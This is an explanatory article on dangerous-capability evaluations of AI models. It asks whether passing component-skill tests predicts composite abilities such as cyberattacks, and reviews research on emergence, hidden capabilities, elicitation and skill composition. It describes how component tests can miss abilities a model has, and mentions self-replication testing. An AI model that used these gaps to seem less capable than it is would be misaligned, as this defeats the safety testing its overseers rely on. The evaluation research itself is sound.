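# Do AI models that master component skills reliably acquire the dangerous abilities that combine them?

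## What component skills, composite tasks and precursor warnings are

Before an AI company releases a new model, it usually tests whether the model could do serious harm or help someone else do it. Government institutes and independent research groups also run these tests, which are called dangerous-capability evaluations. Most of the harms, such as breaking into a company's network and stealing its data, require many smaller abilities used in the right order. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early plan for such testing, predicts that the riskiest scenarios will combine several dangerous abilities. Yet evaluators often test the smaller abilities one at a time and infer the risk of the harm from the results. Whether that inference holds depends on how the smaller abilities relate to the larger one they make up.

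Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, illustrate the relation with a burglar who wants to empty a vault. The burglar needs locksmithing, which requires skill with tools, precision, good hand-eye coordination and knowledge of how locks work. At the most basic level, the burglar must be able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools.

Emptying the vault is a *composite task* because it requires several smaller abilities, used together or in sequence. A *component skill* is a smaller ability that someone tests on its own as a supposed part of the larger task. A *precursor* is a simpler ability that people expect to appear before a dangerous one and therefore watch as a warning sign. One ability can be both, but "component" refers to what a task requires and "precursor" to what appears first. Pistillo and Stix combine the two ideas by treating precursors as "but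 for" skills, without which the dangerous action is impossible. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, proposed making such skills the triggers for developers' safety measures.

An *end-to-end test* has the model do every step of the composite task itself. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists planning, tool use and repeated refinement among the things such a test may involve, and a test of one skill can leave out all of them.

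Two more terms describe the conditions of a test. A language model alone only produces text. To act, it needs a *harness*, the software that gives it tools and memory and calls it repeatedly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus its harness, and includes scheduling checks and recovery among the harness's functions. *Elicitation* is testers' use of prompting, tools or further training to bring out what a model can do. For the most demanding cases, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) recommends repeatedly changing the prompts, training and harness until further work brings little or no improvement.

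### Sufficiency and necessity

Component skills are sufficient for a composite task if a model that passes every component test also succeeds at the task, and necessary if a model cannot do the task while one of its components still tests as absent. Either condition could fail in *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a test environment for AI assistants that scores skills separately from finished tasks. An assistant can pass skill checks within a task it fails, and completing a task does not establish that it showed every skill the task supposedly required.

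Whether component skills are sufficient for a composite task is a separate question from whether they are necessary. A burglar who can open every practice lock may still bungle the burglary, so skill with locks isn't sufficient, and it isn't necessary either if the burglar can buy the combination from a guard.

Safety arguments rely mostly on a skill being necessary for an attack. If the model fails a test of that skill, evaluators infer that it cannot carry out the attack. This is a *rule-out inference*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the typical use of dangerous-capability evaluations at Google DeepMind, where a model that lacks the required capabilities needs no safeguards against the misuse in question. Goemans and colleagues build a full argument of this kind for hacking. In their template, a test is adequate only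 if failing it implies that the risk is of no concern.

A rule-out inference requires each component skill it tests to be necessary for the attack, but it doesn't require the skills together to be sufficient. If a skill is unnecessary, a model could fail that test and still carry out the attack, and a developer who relied on the result could release a dangerous model believing it to be safe. If the skills are insufficient, a model can pass every component test and still fail at the attack. A developer who acted on those passes has raised a false alarm, which costs money and delays a product. Sufficiency therefore still matters for deciding how much alarm a pass deserves.

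A component skill can turn out to be unnecessary because there is another way to reach the goal. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) state that success at the test must be required for success at the dangerous task, and that a single unanticipated route breaks the argument. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a user, a hired worker or another AI system can sometimes supply an ability the model lacks, so which skills are necessary depends on who is using the model. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) considers an attack by a company's own software developer and drops general programming from the list of critical skills, because this attacker can already program.

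Tests can also miss a component skill that the model has. Barnett and Thiergart give an example in a companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). On a benchmark of software weaknesses, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common class of memory error. When Project Naptime put the same model in a better harness, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests give only lower bounds on ability. They add that a model that narrowly fails every component test might look safe, yet learn what it lacks from the material in front of it during the full task, which is a problem for any scheme that tests components separately.

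### The product baseline and the effect of retries

The simplest way to estimate a model's success rate on a composite task is to multiply its success rates on the steps. This *product baseline* is the rate the model would have if the steps were independent and it tried each of them once. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, the baseline is $p^n$. Ten steps at 95% each give about 60%, and ten at 99% give about 90%. Wang and colleagues calculate that even at 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at the 69th step.

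Most real tasks allow more than one try at some steps. A hacker whose first exploit crashes can write another. If a task has ten steps and each try at a step has an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of completing all ten with one try each is about 11%. With three tries per step, a step fails only if all three tries fail, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. Each step then succeeds 99.2% of the time, and all ten succeed about 92% of the time.

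The second figure assumes that the model detects every failure, since it won't try again after a failure it misses. If it detects only half of its failures, the 92% falls to about 30%.

| Success rate per try | Ten steps, one try each | Up to three tries, half of failures noticed | Up to three tries, all failures noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 30% | 92% |
| 95% | 60% | 77% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 90% | 95% | over 99.9% |

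Retries also matter when evaluators use failure on a component skill to rule out the composite ability. A model that succeeds at a component one time in five would fail most tests of it, but with ten tries and a reliable way to tell success from failure, it would complete that step 89% of the time.

In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from errors that the environment announced, though one was rejected 468 times for choosing invalid building sites before seven of its attempts succeeded. The agents had much more trouble with long tasks when no error message prompted them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that agents seldom recovered from a first mistake and rarely even detected it. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs and found that 72% contained evidence against the error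 before the run failed. In 88% of those, no agent acted on the evidence. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it leaves out every run that an agent rescued.

Models also get better at noticing their mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared failed runs of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 with those of a newer model and found that the newer one was much more likely to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating it. A new model or harness can therefore raise the success rate on a whole task while barely changing the single-try scores on its parts.

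Researchers have struggled to establish whether agents follow the baseline in practice. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that their record on software tasks fits a constant risk of failure throughout a task. If so, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord changed position in 2026, after further analyses suggested that agents' failure rate falls as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show whether the risk is constant or falling, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, would produce the same apparent fall.

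Comparing parts with the whole is cleaner when both are measured on the same material. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) did this for 19 models, using tasks on simulated web services such as renewing an expired login or repairing a malformed request. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks. Multiplying that rate over a chain of twenty predicts a pass rate of about 35%, but the model passed 72.7% of those chains. For all the models pooled, on the nine sets of chains with no sign of grading problems, predicted and actual pass rates agreed for chains of two subtasks but differed by 33 percentage points for chains of twenty.

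Wan and colleagues offer two explanations but do not measure how much each contributes. First, the grader checks only the last subtask of a chain and the earlier results it depends on, so some earlier mistakes do not affect the score. Second, a model that handles the early subtasks in a simulated service tends to handle the later ones too, so failures cluster instead of occurring independently. Part of the gap may therefore come from the grading, and the 33 points are a poor guide to how far a real attack would exceed its baseline.

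If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time, the chance that all ten succeed is between 50% and 95%, however the steps depend on one another. Those limits assume that each step still succeeds 95% of the time inside the chain, which may not be true. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) tested household robot skills from carefully chosen starting positions. Opening a door worked 7 times out of 7, and picking up an object worked 28 times out of 29. When an agent called the same trained skills one after another, each started from whatever state the previous one had left. The skills became unreliable, and success at whole tasks was close to zero. The trials were few and the two kinds of test used different criteria for success, but neither easily explains such a large drop.

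The product is thus a reference point, and a real result can be higher or lower. But *FORTIS* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within their permissions, describes its product as an optimistic upper bound. It multiplies a score for choosing the right skill by a score for using it properly, and gets less than 15% for every model. The product is an upper bound only if models that do well at one stage are no more likely to do well at the other, and the correlated successes in *APIFlow-Bench* are a reason to doubt that.

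### Why evaluators test parts at all

Evaluators often can't responsibly test the whole task, even though doing so would avoid these difficulties. Breaking into a real network without the owner's consent is a crime, and making a dangerous virus to find out whether a model helps would create the hazard that the test is meant to guard against. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a badly managed test of whether a model can spread copies of itself could end with the model doing so.

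Expense is another reason to test components. The most direct way to measure *uplift*, how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it, is an experiment with human participants, but Goemans and colleagues call such studies expensive and methodologically challenging. They instead build their hacking tests from capture-the-flag exercises, which a computer can mark because the solver proves success by finding a hidden string of characters. Component tests are also more informative when models can't yet complete the whole task, because a model that fails a complete attack scores zero whether it went wrong at the first step or the last.

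These are good reasons, but none of them shows that a skill is necessary. A skill can be cheap to test and easy to mark even if the dangerous task doesn't require it. Goemans and colleagues also acknowledge, as one weakness of their own template, that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to pick tasks the model does badly.

Evaluators have tested both the component skills and something at least close to the full ability for three dangerous abilities: complete attacks on computer networks, self-replication by AI systems, and practical laboratory work with viruses. Most of the obstacles to such testing don't arise with harmless tasks, and an experimenter can even choose which component skills a model learns before giving it a task that combines them.

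## Image models that learned shape, size and colour before combining them

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. The training pictures were simple enough for the researchers to list every component skill. Each showed one object with a shape (circle or triangle), a colour (red or blue) and a size (large or small), properties the researchers call *concepts*. The researchers requested a picture by giving the model one binary digit per concept instead of a sentence, so errors in interpreting language could not affect the result.

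Three concepts with two values each give eight classes of object. The 5,000 training images came from only four of these: large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. Each of the last three differs from the large red circle in one property, so the data contained an example of every change the model had to learn. In this experiment, a component skill is the ability to set one concept to a requested value, and the composite task is to draw a combination that never appeared in training.

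*Concept distance* is the number of concepts in which two classes differ. A small blue circle is at distance 1 from the training data, because it differs from the large blue circle only in size. A small blue triangle is at distance 2, because every training class differs from it in at least two concepts.

New combinations appeared in order of distance, nearest first. By the fourth epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes. Until about the tenth, it made nearly everything red, the colour of three of the four training classes. Blue objects at distance 1 appeared around epoch 20, and the small blue triangle appeared last, around epoch 40. When the researchers added a fourth concept, a black or white background, new combinations again appeared in order of distance.

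### How one slow skill held back the picture

Okawa and colleagues trained three classifiers, one per concept, to score the pictures without human judges. The classifiers showed that colour lagged far behind shape and size for the small blue triangle. An additive score of the three results, which credits each concept separately, rose smoothly through training, while a multiplicative score, the product of the three probabilities, stayed low and then jumped.

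Suppose the model always gets shape and size right and never gets colour right. The average of the three accuracies is 67%, and their product is zero. If colour accuracy improves to 50%, the average rises to 83% and the product to 50%. The average suggests a fairly accurate model that has improved slightly, but the model has gone from never producing a small blue triangle when asked for one to producing it half the time.

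The researchers built the multiplication into the score, so the jump alone is not a discovery about neural networks. The product is still the right score for anyone who needs the whole image to be correct, and it exposes a weak skill that an average hides. But much of the suddenness in this example came from colour, which improved late. Shape and size were near 100%, so the product was almost the same as the colour score and multiplying added little.

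Okawa and colleagues proposed more generally that some abrupt gains in large networks may occur because a task requires several skills at once, so progress on each skill barely improves performance on the task until the model has learned the last of them.

### A toy model of sudden arrival

A short calculation shows how this can happen even when no skill is slower than the rest. Suppose a task requires *n* skills. At each step of training, the model has probability *p* of acquiring any skill it still lacks, and it never forgets one. The chance that a given skill is still missing after *t* steps is $(1-p)^t$, so the chance that the model has it is $1-(1-p)^t$. If the skills arrive independently, the chance that the model has all of them is

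$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

To find when this reaches a chosen threshold $P^*$, take the *n*th root of both sides and solve for *t*. Rounded up to a whole step, the critical time is

$$t^* = \left\lceil \frac{\log\left(1-(P^*)^{1/n}\right)}{\log(1-p)} \right\rceil$$

With *p* = 0.1 and a threshold of 50%, a single skill takes 7 steps, a task that requires four skills takes 18, and one that requires sixteen takes 30.

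| Training steps | Any one skill | Four-skill task | Sixteen-skill task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52% | 7% | under 0.01% |
| 18 | 85% | 52% | 7% |
| 30 | 96% | 84% | 50% |
| 40 | 99% | 94% | 79% |

The formula multiplies the chances that training has already produced each skill, while the similar-looking product baseline multiplies success rates on attempts. In any one training run of the toy model, the composite ability switches from absent to present when the model learns the last skill, so the smooth percentages describe many runs together.

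At step 18, a typical run has 13 or 14 of the sixteen skills and cannot do the whole task. An evaluator who tested only the whole task would find nothing in 93% of runs, although half of all runs will have the ability twelve steps later. Tests of the separate skills would give a much earlier warning, but they would be less useful for working out when the ability arrives. Between steps 18 and 30, the average skill rises only from 85% to 96%, while the share of runs that can do the whole task rises from 7% to 50%. A tester would need to measure the separate skills precisely at high scores, where most tests have few hard questions left.

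The critical time also grows only logarithmically with the number of skills. Going from four skills to sixteen adds 12 steps, and each further quadrupling adds about 13. If real training resembled this, the large number of skills in a cyberattack would delay a model's ability to carry one out by less than one might hope.

The model's assumptions are strong, though. Learning one skill probably helps with learning others, which would make the combined ability appear earlier, and one unusually hard skill could delay it. The assumption that all skills are learned at the same speed doesn't fit the experiment with shapes, where colour was learned much more slowly. Most importantly, the model assumes that a network can combine the skills as soon as it has them all.

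### When the model saw everything and could not recombine it

Okawa and colleagues found a case where that last assumption fails. They replaced the small red circles in the training data with small blue triangles. The data still contained both shapes, both colours and both sizes, but every small object was a triangle. The model then drew a small triangle when asked for a small circle, whether red or blue.

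The researchers then tried to repair the model with fine-tuning, which means further training on selected examples. Adding large blue triangles did not help, even when each update was as large as in the original training. Adding small circles of either colour overwrote what the model had learned before, so it lost combinations it could previously draw.

This model could draw a circle and could draw something small, so it would have passed a test that asked for each in a familiar setting. But it had never learned to change size while leaving shape alone, which is what the researchers mean by a skill. Component tests can therefore overstate how well a model will combine skills if they check each skill only alongside the features it appeared with in training.

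The amount of data mattered as well as its arrangement. The researchers varied the number of images of one class from 0 to 300 and found that the model started changing colour with about ten large blue circles. Changing shape required a larger number of large red triangles, and the skill did not appear with fewer. The researchers suggest that developers who filter harmful material out of training data may not have to remove every example. However, the two thresholds were very different even in this simple setting, so these results can't be used to set a safe number for a real hazard.

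### Skills that ordinary prompts did not reveal

So far a skill has counted as absent if the model fails to show it when asked. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, tested that assumption with a still smaller set of pictures. They trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, and asked for small blue ones. Early in training, a model drew something close to one of the kinds of circle it was trained on. Its pictures then abruptly began to shift towards the right answer. The researchers suspected that the model could already control colour and size separately by then, before its pictures were correct.

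They checked by requesting the small blue circle in three ways at successive points in training, in five separate runs:

- An ordinary prompt gave the correct values for colour and size.
- An exaggerated prompt asked for a stronger blue than the training images contained.
- An intervention inside the network added or subtracted the components of its internal signals that correspond to a concept such as "blue".

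All five runs produced small blue circles from about 6,000 training steps onward when given exaggerated prompts or internal interventions. With ordinary prompts, some runs succeeded at about 8,000 steps and others never did.

The interventions seem to have revealed the ability instead of supplying it, since they failed before about 6,000 steps and then began to work at roughly the same point in every run. Park and colleagues also took the part of the finished network that processes the request and put it into earlier versions of the network. In runs where ordinary prompts eventually worked, the transplant made them work at about the point in training when the other interventions began to work. The later stage of training thus seems mainly to connect the request to a skill the network already has.

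The result was more extreme for a model trained on photographs of celebrities. Its training data included no women wearing hats, and after two million training steps it still did not produce them from ordinary prompts. Interventions inside the network did produce them, with accuracy that began to rise at about 500,000 steps.

Psychologists describe this as the difference between competence, having an ability, and performance, using it in a given situation. The difference makes it dangerous to rule out a combined ability because a component seems to be missing, since a model can have the component and still fail every test of it. The usual remedy is elicitation, and the exaggerated prompt shows that the step needed to draw out a hidden ability can be small enough for an ordinary user to find by accident. The internal intervention requires access to the network itself, which outside testers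 often lack but anyone who downloads an open model has.

Large language models show something similar with facts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three open models and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise correct answers from the models' internal activity. It ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than any score based on the models' output probabilities, with an average relative gap of 40%. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Repeated sampling, a common way of eliciting more from a model, would have missed those facts. However, recognising an answer is easier than using it, so the classifier's success does not show that the model could act on those facts.

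In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared base models, which have had only general training, with versions trained further to reason at length. By adjusting a base model's internal signals at selected moments, they closed about 76% of the performance gap on mathematics problems when the further training had used trial, error and reward, and only 11% when it had used another model's worked solutions. The first figure suggests that many of the reasoning steps were already in the base model. But the reasoning model supplied the signal for when to intervene, so an evaluator with only the base model could not have run this test.

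### Whether the jump is in the model or in the score

Researchers were already debating sudden abilities in AI models when the experiments with shapes appeared. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For instance, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, but performance rose sharply at 13 billion.

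Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring produced most such jumps. If errors on different digits are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is the accuracy on each digit multiplied together, as in the product baseline. As accuracy per digit climbs steadily from 50% to 90%, the score on five-digit answers rises from 3% to 59%. Okawa and colleagues applied the same multiplication to shape, size and colour. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 credit for partly correct sums, its improvement looked smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on a large benchmark appeared under just two scores, neither of which gives partial credit.

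Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring can disguise gradual gains, but objected that it doesn't explain why models suddenly get better at the intermediate steps of a problem. They also pointed to jumps on multiple-choice tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing too, and that jumps in one family of models disappeared when they scored the probability given to each option.

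The partial-credit scores also have problems. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) note in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that one of them counts 2724 as nearly correct when the true sum is 9724, because only one digit is wrong. They also list tasks, including French-to-English translation, on which performance jumped even with partial credit.

On safety, the two sides disagreed less than it seemed. An attacker who needs every step to work gains little from completing only some of them, so a jump in the all-or-nothing score can mean a real jump in danger. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is useful in practice because a finer measure may give warning of that danger. It can do so only if it rises before the all-or-nothing score, and much of the work since 2025 bears on whether it does.

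For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small models of each size to add long numbers. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines a network's starting values, among other things. At many sizes the copies split into two groups, one that could add numbers longer than those in training and one that mostly could not. The share of successful copies rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped once successes became the majority. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact scoring with a continuous measure of error.

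A sudden jump in ability between two model sizes can be real for those two models and still be partly due to luck. Developers usually train a large model once, so if it lacks an ability, that is weak evidence that another model of the same size would lack it too. Even when individual models show jumps, average performance across many models can look smooth. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang of thousands of public models, in which none of twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition.

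*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked inside the network for the cause, following ten training runs at each of five sizes of a small language model. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, the probability given to the correct next token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two consecutive snapshots of training. Probability is continuous, so the choice of score cannot explain this. The jump coincided with new attention patterns, which determine which earlier parts of a text a model uses to predict the next token. The task required at least two such patterns, one for looking at the previous token and one for copying.

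When the researchers copied the new patterns into the snapshot from before the jump, it gained most of the ability. This matches the multiplicative account, since several parts inside the network must all be in place before the behaviour appears. The researchers needed the later model to choose which patterns to copy, so the procedure cannot yet forecast the jump.

Together these results rule out the strong claim that emergence is always an effect of measurement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, also concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not others, including sharp changes in continuous measures during a single training run. The review treats it as an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal workings. No theory predicts these jumps, and according to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), nobody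 can tell in advance which tasks a larger model will be able to do and which require a different internal structure.

### From coloured shapes to language

Okawa and colleagues compare their shapes to the mice and fruit flies used in neuroscience, which can suggest hypotheses about the human brain but not settle them. The shapes have a complete, known list of concepts, and every training image shows a value of each concept. Nobody has such a list for hacking or laboratory work. The model also makes its picture in a single attempt, so it has no chance to notice a failed step and repeat it. Park and colleagues add that real concepts, unlike colour and size, are often hierarchical or describe relations between things.

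Some of the pattern also appears in richer data. On the celebrity photographs, Okawa and colleagues again found that models generally learned to produce combinations later when these were further from the training data. They attributed the one exception to an imbalance between men and women in the set. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) reports that diffusion models learn the rules of an artificial grammar level by level. It also predicts that a model with too little training will produce output that is coherent in small stretches but not overall, and confirms this on ordinary photographs and web text.

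*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test in language models. The researchers tracked 53 simple tasks and 38 composites of them through the training of models with up to 13 billion parameters. One composite turns "write" into "WRITING" by changing the verb form and then capitalising the word. Tasks passed a fixed accuracy in a similar order across models, even ones with different training data. But the simple tasks were an incomplete guide to the composites. The researchers used similarities in the models' internal activity to predict a composite's progress from other tasks, and for every model the error was larger when they used only simple tasks than when they could also use other composites.

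In 54 of 76 cases, the models passed the accuracy threshold on the composite no earlier than on either component. In 19 they passed on the composite before one component, and in 3 before both. These 22 reversals are odd because the researchers built each composite by chaining its components. Either the models reached the answer some other way, or the component test understated a skill they already had, as ordinary prompts did in Park and colleagues' experiment. In all 22 cases, it would have been wrong for part of training to conclude from a failed component test that the model couldn't do the composite.

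## Language models asked to use two learned skills at once

The toy model of sudden arrival assumes that a network can combine skills as soon as it has them all. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested that assumption in language models by installing skills separately, checking that each worked alone, and then asking the models to use two at once.

The researchers installed each skill without changing the model's parameters, so installing one skill could not overwrite another. A language model converts each token of its input into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, before processing it. The researchers put 20 extra embeddings in front of the input and trained these until the model performed the task. Such a block, called a *soft prompt*, acts like an instruction that corresponds to no real words.

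Six of the skills transform strings of digits. One moves the first digit to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, turning 66473782 into 66747328. The composite task is to apply two skills in order, so here the model must turn 26647378 into 66747328. Six more skills edit short records, for instance by doubling a total or capitalising a surname.

### One call and two calls

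In *one-call composition*, the model receives the input and both soft prompts in a single request and must give the final answer directly. In *two-call composition*, it receives the input with only the first soft prompt, and its answer becomes the input to a second request with the second soft prompt. The researchers chose the skills and their order in both conditions, so the model did not have to plan.

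| Task and model (size in billions of parameters) | One call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 6.4% | 100% |
| Digits, Gemma-3 (1) | 2.7% | 100% |
| Digits, Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Digits, Qwen2.5 (7) | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Records, Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 7.6% | 100% |
| Records, Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 1.1% | 100% |
| Records, Qwen2.5 (7) | 2.0% | 99.0% |

These are average rates of exactly correct answers on the same inputs in both conditions. Two calls give the model both more computation and a written intermediate result, so the comparison does not show which of these it lacked.

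The gap remains even when both component skills are strong. In the three smaller digit models, the two skills' separate accuracies multiply to 100% for the average pair, so the product baseline predicts near-perfect composition. The largest digit model did have a weak component. In one of its three training runs, it correctly replaced each digit with its remainder after division by three only 3% of the time. Leaving out that run raises two-call accuracy from 88.2% to 98.1%. Among this model's pairs whose skills both scored at least 90% alone, the baseline was 99.9% and one-call accuracy was 1.4%. An evaluator who required 90% on each skill would have passed 70 of the 72 digit skills but would have learned almost nothing about whether a model could use two of them at once.

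The difficulty of the final answer does not explain the gap either. One skill marks each digit as odd or even, and another shifts the whole string by one place, so the answer is the same in either order. The smallest model succeeded 69% of the time when asked to mark and then shift, but about 3% of the time or less when asked to shift and then mark. Most wrong answers on the digit tasks matched neither skill applied alone. On the records, the model more often made the first edit and left out the second. The researchers looked inside the networks but found no shared cause.

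### Familiar partners

The digit models already knew some operations, such as reversing a string, from earlier training. The training examples for each new skill included some that combined it with these familiar operations, but none that combined it with another new skill. When a new skill was paired with a familiar operation, median one-call accuracy was 100% on all four models, whichever came first. Some pairs did worse, mostly on the two larger Qwen models. On the 1.5-billion-parameter one, for example, accuracy was below 90% for 26 of 108 pairs when the familiar operation came first.

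This control shows that a soft prompt can work alongside another operation in one call, so the failures depend on which skills the model has to combine. It cannot show why the combinations with familiar skills worked, because the model had both learned those skills in its own parameters and seen them alongside the new skill during training.

A later test on two Qwen models helps to separate these. The researchers trained skills next to other soft prompts, and median one-call accuracy with those partners reached 98% and 95%, so a partner doesn't have to be built into the model. When they replaced each partner with a separately trained soft prompt for the same operation, one that was at least 90% accurate alone, the medians fell to 13% and 0.5%. Training had apparently fitted the skill to one particular block of numbers rather than to the operation those numbers produce.

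Practice on a combination could also damage a component. The researchers retrained one block of a failing digit pair on eight examples of the two skills together. Median accuracy on the combinations then ranged from 4% to 52% across models, but the retrained block's median accuracy on its own task was only 1% to 23%. Someone who tested only the component might have concluded that the skill was gone, even though the combination worked better than before. Rehearsing the original task during retraining mostly prevented the loss.

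The size of the gap seems to depend on the use of soft prompts, which are an unusual way to give a model a skill. The researchers also wrote out the record edits as ordinary instructions with worked examples. For pairs that edit different fields, the 7-billion-parameter model scored an average of 98 points lower in one call than in two with soft prompts, but only 4 points lower with written instructions. All six pairs in which the order of the edits matters still did much worse in one call with written instructions.

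### When examples of the parts hurt the whole

Outside such experiments, a model may have to work out for itself which skills a task requires. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had models do this from examples in the prompt, a process called in-context learning.

The researchers tested 12 open models on nine composite tasks. In one, an asterisk before two words means "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign after them means "swap the words". With both symbols, "Eager Proud" becomes "Humble Listless". Each prompt mixed examples of the two simple tasks with examples of the composite one, followed by a new composite question.

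Adding composite examples improved performance, but adding simple examples usually hurt it. The average accuracy of Llama-13B, a 2023 model, fell by 7.5% when the number of examples of each simple task rose from 2 to 30.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to models not recognising that the question combines two tasks. A model matches the question to whichever examples look similar and performs only the task they show. As the share of opposite-word examples grew, models more often gave the opposites without swapping them. The matching seems to rely on the symbols, because adding simple examples made almost no difference when the composite task used different symbols from the simple tasks.

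Composite examples with the intermediate step written out did not reliably fix the problem, because models sometimes applied a skill at the wrong step. Accuracy improved when the researchers rewrote each simple example as a composite example with one step marked as missing. This supports their explanation because the rewritten examples demonstrate the same skills and add only information about which step each skill belongs to.

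Testers often put examples in a prompt to elicit a model's abilities. Examples of the component skills could make the model look worse at the composite task than it is. However, the result comes mostly from older models, and the tasks use invented symbols whose meaning no model could know beforehand.

### Two facts and the question that joins them

Researchers had already found a similar failure with facts. A model may know that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that Yoko Ono was Lennon's spouse, yet fail when a single question asks for the spouse of the song's performer. This is a two-hop question because answering it takes two steps, or *hops*, from the song to Lennon and from Lennon to Ono.

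Press and colleagues called the failure the *compositionality gap* in 2022, after testing GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic knowledge. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the test on newer models and a wider range of tasks. They measure the gap among cases where the model gets both single steps right:

$$\text{gap} = 1 - \frac{\text{cases with both steps and the joined question right}}{\text{cases with both steps right}}$$

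If a model knows both facts in 200 cases and correctly answers the joined question in 120 of them, the gap is 40%. The measure counts only cases where the model gets both facts right, so a missing fact cannot cause the gap. This also means the measure tests whether knowing both facts is enough to answer the joined question, but cannot show whether it is necessary.

On four tasks, such as finding the birth year of a book's author, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, but it did not shrink between the models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The gap was 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for a similar model without such reasoning. It was 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. The prompts gave ten pairs of inputs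 and answers instead of full questions, so part of the gap may come from models failing to work out what the task was.

Even when a model answers correctly, it may not have taken both steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate result in the network's internal signals. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave a word's opposite in Spanish, they could usually detect the English opposite, but when it gave the birth year of a film's director, they almost never detected the director.

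Some correct answers come from shortcuts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model has probably seen Johansson and the answer, the United States, in the same texts many times, so it could connect them without knowing the year. The researchers therefore removed questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training.

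### Reasoning with and without written steps

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled out such shortcuts by teaching four models, including GPT-4o, invented facts about couples and their birthplaces. One document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data also included solved two-hop questions about 450 couples, so that the models could learn to join such facts. The researchers then asked the models about 243 other couples.

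The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They answered most of the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, known as a *chain of thought*, but did no better than chance when they had to answer at once. Balesni and colleagues tried to get a Llama model to do *latent* reasoning, which happens only inside the network, without written steps. They forced the network to store the first facts in earlier layers than the second ones, and separately rewarded it for representing the intermediate person, but neither method worked.

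The Llama model did join some facts without written steps when both had appeared in the same training document or when both were in the prompt. It also had some success when only one fact was invented. After learning a fictional person's favourite programming language, for example, it could sometimes name the language's real creator. Accuracy was above 99% on the invented facts and about 65% on the real ones, and multiplying these gives a baseline of about 64%. Two-hop accuracy was about 20%, far below that baseline, but no shortcut could have produced it, so the model had some ability to reason without written steps.

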